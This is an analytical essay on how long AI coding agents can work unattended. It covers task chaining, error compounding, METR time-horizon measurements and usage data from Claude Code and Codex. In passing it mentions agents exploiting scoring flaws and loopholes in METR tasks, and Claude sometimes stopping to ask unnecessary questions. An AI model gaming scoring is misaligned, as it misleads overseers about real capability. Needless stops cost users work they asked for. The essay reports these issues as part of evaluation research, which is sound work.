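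Scoring arguments is less like product work, since there is no customer and nothing to build, but it does separate judgment from missing information. The model is given both the position and the critique, so it can't do badly merely because it hasn't read the support tickets. The task is somewhat like predicting what a manager would think of a proposal, and the result suggests that access to company records wouldn't by itself bring an agent's judgment up to a person's. However, a model that disagrees with the human rater may occasionally be right.

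METR's work on individual models also shows faster progress on tasks that a program can check. In September it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks, but METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The past year's improvement in evaluation design is therefore a poor basis for predicting when agents will match people.

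### Where human judgment goes

Many practitioners expect people to keep making the important choices, but at different times. In Osmani's account, human judgment moves to the start and end of the work. At the start, people decide what the product is for, how the system should fit together and what standard of quality it must meet. At the end, they weigh the evidence and risks and take responsibility for the release. This account fits the fact that people can state many preferences, and delegate much of their authority, before a run begins.

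Osmani's own results show that some decisions still come up during the work. In a demonstration, agents added features to a small film app. A search feature took 7 minutes and passed every check the first time, but a feature for saving favourite films took 56 minutes, with two rejections and a human decision in the middle.

The opposing view is that agents will gradually take over product choices as well. Its supporters can cite the progress from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4 in deciding when to ask, the improvement in METR's evaluation-design task, and Anthropic's finding that a model's choice of the next research step beat the human's more often than not. The human standard is also not very high, since a busy manager may decide after reading ten tickets, while an agent could read all of them. Feldt and colleagues similarly argue that agents can change how organisations work without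 matching the best human engineer, because expert attention is scarce and most decisions get little of it.

This view is most convincing for small decisions that are easy to reverse and rest on facts the company has recorded. Choosing a default file format is one example, as long as somebody will notice if the choice is wrong. The case for having a person decide is much stronger when a choice divides customers, commits the company or can't be undone. Better models would get fewer of these decisions wrong, but that wouldn't give an agent the right to make them.

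Some product decisions, but not all, need something agents lack, and people can supply part of it before the agent starts. An unattended run has to stop only when the agent reaches a consequential choice that nobody foresaw. The agent also has to recognise such a choice, and in the Ambig-SWE tests even the best model, when strongly encouraged to ask, failed to ask for clarification on roughly one in six incomplete requests.

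## What joining tasks into a chain gains and risks

When an agent stops for a person to make a decision, that person usually has to spend time reading the work done so far before deciding. An agent that completes several steps before a single check at the end saves the person most of that reading. But each extra step is another chance for an error, and one error can ruin all the later work that depends on it.

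### A model of chained work

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off with an economic model. In the model, production is a fixed sequence of necessary steps, and a firm can do each step in one of three ways. A person can do it by hand. In an augmented step, an AI does the work and a person reviews it. In an automated step, an AI passes its output straight to another AI step and nobody reviews it. A chain is a run of automated steps that ends with an augmented one, so a person sees only the final result.

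One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. The data scientist might do the first and last steps by hand and leave the middle three to an AI, reading only the draft report.

Doing step *i* by hand takes time *tᵢᴹ*. Using AI takes *tᵢᴬ* of a person's time per attempt, to write the request and review the result. The attempt succeeds with probability *qᵢ* = α^*dᵢ*, where α measures the quality of the AI on a scale from 0 to 1 and *dᵢ* is how difficult the step is for it. The person repeats the request until it works, which takes *tᵢᴬ*/*qᵢ* on average. A chain works only if every step in it does, so a chain of *n* steps costs

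*tₙᴬ* / (*q₁* × *q₂* × … × *qₙ*)

The numerator covers only the last step because reviewing a report takes the same time whether the AI did two earlier steps or three. But each added step makes the chain more likely to fail. The model leaves out the AI's running time.

### The invoice export as a chain

If every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, and failures are independent, *n* steps all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. Ten steps all succeed about 60% of the time if each has a 95% chance of success, but only about 20% of the time if each has an 85% chance. When an agent is already reliable, a small improvement can greatly increase the number of steps it can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that the chance of success falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step can therefore do about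 69 steps before its chance of success drops to 50%, and one with 99.9% accuracy can do about 693.

Suppose the developer's first message answers all the product questions about the invoice export, and the agent has ten equally difficult steps left, each of which it gets right with probability *p*. The developer needs 5 minutes to check one step or 15 minutes to check the finished export, and the agent redoes whichever step or export fails. Checking each step separately then takes the developer 10 × 5/*p* minutes on average, while running the steps as a single chain and checking only the finished export takes 15/*p*¹⁰ minutes.

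| Success per step | Ten separate checks | One chain of ten | Two chains of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 59 min | 76 min | 68 min |
| 87.5% | 57 min | 57 min | 58 min |
| 95% | 53 min | 25 min | 39 min |
| 99% | 51 min | 17 min | 32 min |

If the agent gets each task right 95% of the time, it needs an average of 1.7 attempts to get the whole chain right, and the developer spends less than half as long as they would checking each task separately. At 85%, the agent needs about five attempts, and chaining wastes the developer's time.

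Suppose the first message didn't say what to do about very large accounts, and the query in step 5 finds a customer with 100,000 rows. If the developer checks the first five steps before deciding, the job becomes two chains. At 95% they take about 39 minutes plus the decision, so the interruption adds 14 minutes even if the decision takes only one minute. The developer could avoid this delay by answering without checking, but a faulty query might have produced the 100,000 rows.

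The agent could also guess. If the developer spots a wrong guess at the final check, fixing it takes one extra attempt, or 15 minutes. If the guess has an even chance of being right, the expected total is about 33 minutes, which is still less than stopping. This counts against the premise that a wrong guess does more harm than a question, as long as the final check catches the mistake before it does any damage.

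If a check takes the same time however long the chain is, people spend the least time checking per completed step when the chain has about −1/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the chance that each step succeeds. That is 19 or 20 steps at 95% and about 100 at 99%. Chains of that length succeed on only 37% of attempts, so using them makes sense only if attempts cost little and people can quickly recognise a failure. In practice, longer chains take longer to check because they produce more to read.

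### Which steps go to the AI

Chaining can make it worth giving an AI a step that a person would do faster. Suppose the developer could do step 6 by hand in 4 minutes, while having the agent do it and checking the result takes 5.3 minutes on average. On its own, the step should go to the developer. But doing it by hand splits the chain into runs of five and four steps and raises the total from 25 minutes to 42, so it is faster overall to let the agent do it. Demirer and colleagues describe another reason a firm may prefer the AI even where it is slower. If managing the AI takes much less skill than doing the work, a firm that can reorganise its jobs can hire someone on a lower wage.

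The order of the steps also matters. In one of their examples, each step takes 5 units of time by hand or 1 unit with AI. The AI always succeeds at half the steps, but succeeds at the rest only one time in ten. If easy and hard steps alternate, a ten-step job takes 30 units. If the five easy steps come first, the AI can do them in one chain and the job takes 26. Their "fragmentation index" measures how scattered the steps suited to AI are, and they prove that it stays within a constant factor of the lowest possible cost. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Shahidi, one of the economists, told Burnham that if one step is very hard for the AI, "that single task is going to undermine the entire operation".

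A product decision that needs a person breaks a chain in the same way. In the original list for the invoice export, these decisions come at steps 2, 3, 4 and 7, which leaves the agent runs of one, two and three steps. At 95% per step, runs that short are quickest to check step by step, which takes a total of about 32 minutes. If the developer makes all four decisions at the start, the other six steps form a single chain that takes about 20 minutes to check. Making decisions early therefore saves time even if it doesn't reduce their number.

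The gains from better AI are uneven. In the invoice example, an improvement from 85% to 87.5% per step saves less than two minutes. A further rise to 95% saves about 32 minutes, because chaining becomes worthwhile. In a two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, where one step is difficult for AI, the cost falls from 18 to about 12.5 as α rises from 0.25 to 0.77. Above 0.77 the firm can chain both steps, and the cost falls to 2 as α approaches 1. A company could therefore see little benefit from several generations of models and then a large benefit from the next.

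### Evidence from 872 occupations

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues used a US Department of Labor database of about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations. They combined it with human ratings of which tasks suit AI, and with Anthropic's records of the tasks people use Claude for. They used those records to label 2,347 tasks as done with AI and treated the rest as manual. The database doesn't give the tasks' order, so they asked GPT-5-mini to arrange each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable sequence.

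As the model predicts, AI tasks tended to occur next to each other. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, longer than in random reorderings. Occupations in which suitable tasks were more scattered also used AI less. After adjusting for the share of tasks that suit AI, an increase of 0.1 in scatter, on a scale with a maximum of 1, went with a reduction of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of tasks done with AI. This association was clear only when suitable tasks included those for which AI would need additional software, and a stricter definition gave no reliable result.

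In a comparison of similar tasks in different occupations, a task was about 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was too. The difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points when the comparison was limited to tasks within the same group of occupations or the same type of activity. In these narrower comparisons, whether a task two places away was done with AI made almost no difference.

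Demirer and colleagues don't claim that these relationships are causal. The task order, which GPT-5-mini generated, is also a weakness because ten alternative prompts produced sequences that only partly agreed, though the main results held. For unattended work, the most important limitation is that the average run is only 1.45 tasks long, which is barely a chain. The records also combine conversations from many people, so neighbouring AI tasks may be unrelated. The study gives reasonable evidence that AI use clusters, but it doesn't measure whether anyone saves time by checking less often.

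### The half-life model

The steps in a real task are hard to count, but researchers can measure how long the task takes a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. In survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last, this chance is the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the agent's success rate declines exponentially with the length of the task, much as a radioactive substance decays over time. The agent's half-life is then METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

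The model is *pⁿ*, with *n* counting minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for success rate *a* is ln(*a*)/ln(*b*) times the horizon for success rate *b*, so the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 0.014 times the 50% horizon.

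Ord found that this constant-hazard curve fitted METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter, but somewhat overestimated success on short tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported 80% horizons for agents that were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

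In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*). The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, rises during the task if *k* is greater than 1, and falls if *k* is less than 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI models, with every model below 1, and about 0.37 for humans.

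The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. The seven-hour invoice export shows the difference for an agent that completes such a task half the time:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 2 hours 15 minutes | about 1 hour |
| Longest task at 99% success | 6 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Success on a 14-hour task | 25% | 35% |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but predicts a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". An agent's 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to how long a company could leave the agent to do work that must almost always be right.

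### Whether errors become more frequent

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves with *k* below 1 can't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, because they compare different tasks and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It would succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks and 37% of five-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 72% at one hour would predict only 19% at five. The hazard therefore appears to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

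Running the same agent on the same task several times can help separate the two explanations, because it shows how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. In an older set of results, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models. In a newer set, they did so for three of the five such models that could be analyzed this way. In a broader analysis of the newer set, Zhao found a rising hazard for most of the leading models, but for none when using only tasks whose human completion times came from actual attempts rather than estimates.

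Even this method assumes that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this in four experiments with chains of simple arithmetic, where each step used the previous answer. In one, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. The gap was 10 to 16 percentage points in every comparison with this model. With gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 points lower in 96-step tasks than in 48-step tasks.

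The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b, though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. Errors also accumulated faster in the second half of the long tasks, for at least some problems. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to about that of a short task. Checking the work in the middle of a chain may therefore make later steps more reliable, as well as catch earlier mistakes.

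Sinha and colleagues found that errors also build up because a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps when they had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made, and larger models were no less affected.

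Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. But Zhao's models also reasoned before answering and still did worse on longer tasks. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested another possible cause of failure by inserting blocks of text while a model was keeping a written count. The blocks damaged the count far more than the model's work on each item.

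These experiments make a constant error rate unlikely for long mechanical tasks, and most of them suggest that the rate rises. It is much less clear whether the same is true of coding agents. An agent working on real software can run tests, reread files and save notes, and Zhao's arithmetic tasks included none of these. Both of Zhao's models are also much weaker than the best current ones.

### Repeated, repaired and hidden errors

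The cost calculation for the invoice export also assumes that a failed chain is equally likely to succeed on each new attempt. In practice, an agent that fails a task once often fails it again. Zhao cites an analysis of tasks that METR had an agent attempt several times. All the runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Chaining can take more of the developer's time when the agent's errors are concentrated in some jobs, even if more first attempts succeed. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on half of all ten-step jobs and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. It still averages 95% per step, but 67% of its first attempts succeed, compared with 60% if it were 95% accurate on every job. The developer's expected time nevertheless rises from 25 minutes to 29, because the retries are concentrated on the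 harder jobs.

Repairs have the opposite effect, which can be much larger. If an agent gets a step right with probability *p*, and notices and fixes a fraction *r* of its mistakes before moving on, the step ends up right with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. An agent that starts at 85% and fixes four-fifths of its mistakes reaches 97%. The chain of ten then takes about 20 minutes instead of 76, much less than separate checks would take. Compilers and tests make many of these repairs possible.

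METR's 2025 paper reported that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. But other research from that year, cited by Serval, found that models didn't recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

An agent can't repair an error it can't detect, such as a wrong guess about deleted invoices that is also built into its own tests. A person may miss it too, especially when checking ten steps at once. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, about 40% of first attempts at the chain will contain an error. If the developer notices only half of the faulty exports, a quarter of all the exports accepted will still contain an error. Checking each step separately and catching 80% of errors would reduce that to about a tenth. Careless checking would also cut the developer's expected time from 25 minutes to 19, but only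 because less of the faulty work would go back to the agent.

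## How long a task agents can finish in tests

The calculations for the invoice export began with assumed success rates. METR measures success rates by giving agents software tasks that people have already been timed doing. It uses the results to estimate each agent's 50% time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and success criteria that a program can check. It hires people with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the people hired earned bonuses for speed or success, and an attempt failed if it ran past eight hours.

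A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. A single very slow attempt affects it less than an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts at each task, but that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

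METR then runs the agent six times on each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. Reviewers look at suspicious runs in case the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds by *e*^(−β). The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, so the right-hand side is zero and *t* = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one, so the right-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39.

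OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, provides an example. METR first put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that a user of the LessWrong forum, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes from METR's report. Those two points determine the whole curve, with α about 4.01 and β about 0.565:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
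| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 7 hours | 29% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

GPT-5's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, so it would still have had a chance of completing a seven-hour job like the invoice export. But these percentages are averages over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

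### What the horizon leaves out

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write the code in one go where a person would work in stages, and they need to look up fewer things. METR doesn't publish exact run times because these depend heavily on the company hosting the model and on the harness.

The people METR times know little about the project beforehand. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in eight hours. The contractor in the invoice example needs seven hours, but the developer who built the invoice pages might need only three.

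METR's tasks are also well specified. Whoever wrote the instructions has already decided what the program should do and how to tell when it is finished. In the invoice export, the equivalent would be testing the agent only after somebody had made all four product decisions. The time horizon is therefore best understood as measuring how much work an agent can carry out between product decisions. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons for other kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

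### Why a thousand one-hour problems are not a long task

METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent parts. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

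On the GPT-5 curve, the agent has a 66% chance of solving each problem, so it would solve about 660 of the 1,000, and failing at one wouldn't affect the others. If the curve continued to a single 1,000-hour task, far longer than any in METR's suite, the chance of success would be less than 1%.

An orchestrator can therefore keep an agent busy for weeks on a list of unrelated bug reports even if the agent's horizon is only an hour. The agent needs a long horizon when the result of one task determines what the next should be, as with the very large accounts in the invoice export. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing each step.

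Most large projects fall between a list of unrelated problems and a single indivisible task. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. An hour of debugging is very hard to split between two people because each action depends on the exact state of the code. A simple browser game that takes a day to write is a little easier to split, although its parts affect one another. A month's work usually divides quite well, and teams often benefit from writing down how the pieces fit together.

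Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that most software projects lasting many person-months are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in a way that lists of tasks don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed that understanding might take two months. Much of that effort would be task sequencing, and a good deal of it would probably be product decisions, which METR's tasks largely avoid.

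### Horizons from 2019 to November 2026

METR's original suite, published in March 2025, had 170 tasks. The longest horizon among available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 could manage tasks of about two seconds. That is a little more than threefold growth each year.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to the suite and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. It also revised 53 others, some of which had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that agents could exploit. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

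METR's estimates on the larger suite include the following. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, comes from Cotra.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
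| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about twelve times the bottom. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and by February it was running out of them. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

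METR published an update with much longer tasks on 20 November. The Information reported, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. This fits the earlier figures reasonably well, since 12 hours in February would become 40 hours by August at that rate. The horizon is also longer than many informed people expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, though Cotra raised it to more than 100 after seeing the result for Opus 4.6.

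Measurement remains difficult even with the longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues note in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing several people on a week-long task is expensive, and some of them will fail or give up. A working week is therefore a sensible but rough estimate of the current horizon.

### How much the figures depend on tasks and timings

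The change of task suite in January shows how much the choice of tasks affects the results. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Zhao notes that the two suites share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent checks on each other.

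All the tasks also come from areas where AI has improved unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. The trend may therefore not hold for work that is harder to check.

Human times are another source of error, but the estimates in METR's table treat them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons without that assumption. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that most people fail gets the average time of the few who finished it. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17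 to 92 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, that could affect the trend as well, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from how well the models did on it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve rose in close to a straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. On all twelve of the measures they used, their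 curves predicted results on tasks not used to fit them better than a version of METR's formula did.

The flat stretch mainly affects estimates for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons fell between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth of the published figures. Their more important warning for current models is that the straight line may not continue as METR adds longer tasks. If a week-long task were hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-day task, a small improvement could raise the horizon from two days to a week. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon could stay near a week for several generations, even as models improved considerably.

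### Work that passes its tests but needs repair

METR's automatic scoring makes agents look better than they would to a colleague reviewing their work. In August 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with human review by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two mature open-source projects. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent couldn't see the tests that the maintainers had written for their own versions, and its code passed them in 38% of runs.

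METR's reviewers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge. Each attempt had at least three of five kinds of fault, which included too few tests, poor documentation and formatting that broke the project's rules. Only four had passed the maintainers' tests, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair each of these, about a third of the time the original tasks took. The sample was very small, the repair times were rough guesses by people outside the projects, and the agent used a simple harness. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software teams.

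The agent could have avoided those faults without knowing what customers want, by reading the project's rules and writing more tests, so better models and clearer instructions would probably help. Later evidence suggests some progress. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected, for poor code quality or broken conventions, half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, the collection of real problem reports used in the experiments on incomplete requests. Accepting half is much better than accepting none of four, though the projects and models were different.

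The best current models still don't produce finished work consistently. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch's work isn't all programming, but the result shows that a very high score on general tests of ability doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept without changes.

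### What to expect from a one-week horizon

If the invoicing company had an agent with a 40-hour horizon, and its success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours, the length of the invoice export. A developer who had settled all the product questions could start the job before going home and expect, about four times in five, to return the next morning to a version that passed its tests. The tests would have to be good, and the developer would still need time to read and tidy the code.

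The agent would have a 50% chance of completing a job that would take the contractor a week, and about a 36% chance of completing a two-week job. At five times human speed, it would spend about eight hours on the week-long job. A one-week horizon therefore isn't a reason to expect the agent to work productively for a week on one job, although a list of separate jobs could keep it busy for that long.

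The same curve gives a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes, but METR doesn't report horizons at that level. To do so, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For work that must almost always be right, the company should therefore let the agent work alone only where an automatic check or later review would catch a failure before it reached customers.

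These estimates apply to tasks that resemble METR's. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite. The company should therefore test the agent on a few dozen of its own finished jobs before trusting it to work overnight. It should also count how often the agent reached a question that the request didn't answer, since a longer horizon won't remove those stops.

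## How long agents are left alone in everyday work, and how often they finish without help

METR's tests give an agent a complete task to do without human contact. In everyday use, people choose how much to ask for at once, watch some of the work and step in when they like. Companies that make coding agents have published data on how long the agents work between human messages and, more recently, how often they finish a task without help.

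### Turn lengths in Claude Code

The most detailed figures on run time come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

The longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A typical session has about four turns, so about one session in 250 would include a turn that long.

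By mid-February the figure had fallen to about 42 minutes. The number of users had doubled since January, and Anthropic suggests that people may also have moved from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that the longest turns recovered after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. One weakness of the measure is that the percentile can fall when many beginners join, even if every existing user is giving the agent longer jobs.

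### Run time in the second half of 2026

Most of the figures published since the summer give total running time rather than the length of individual turns. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, and more than two-thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once.

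That is about 46 hours of running time per researcher per day, equivalent to nearly six agents running throughout an eight-hour day or about two running around the clock. The same total could come from five overnight jobs or from more than 3,600 turns of 45 seconds each, so it shows that OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, but not how long they leave any one agent alone.

People have also started asking agents to do bigger jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed use of OpenAI's Codex in the first half of 2026 in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which makes it hard to watch each one closely.

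Some runs are far longer than any in Anthropic's percentiles. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run in which Google's model looked for ways to speed up a Google software toolkit. Human reviewers accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four. The accepted ones cut preparation time for long sessions by about 40% and made the software load 21% faster. Google published the example to promote the model. The goal was unusually easy to measure, and the toolkit had nearly 17,000 automatic tests to catch mistakes.

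### When users step in and when Claude asks

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. If interruptions are independent, the chance of at least one in a four-turn session is about 31% for the experienced users and 19% for the newer ones.

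Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the work instead. Someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. In either case, many people who had turned off approvals were still paying attention, so even a 45-minute turn may not have been unattended.

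These figures date from before August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. A beginner who never opens the settings may now skip most approvals too, so the share of sessions without manual approval has become a poor measure of how much users trust the agent.

Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving every step of a long job is impractical. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true percentages are probably lower.

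Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. From samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic lists the most common reasons for each:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
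| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

| Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
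| To change the requirements | 5% |

Wider permissions could have prevented the 23% of stops that were for access or approval. About 48% were for choosing an approach or clarifying a request, where the agent would still have had to guess or ask. Some of those choices were probably product decisions, such as what an export should contain, and others purely technical. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The mix of reasons has probably changed, since auto mode encourages the model to continue without asking.

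### The claim of unused autonomy

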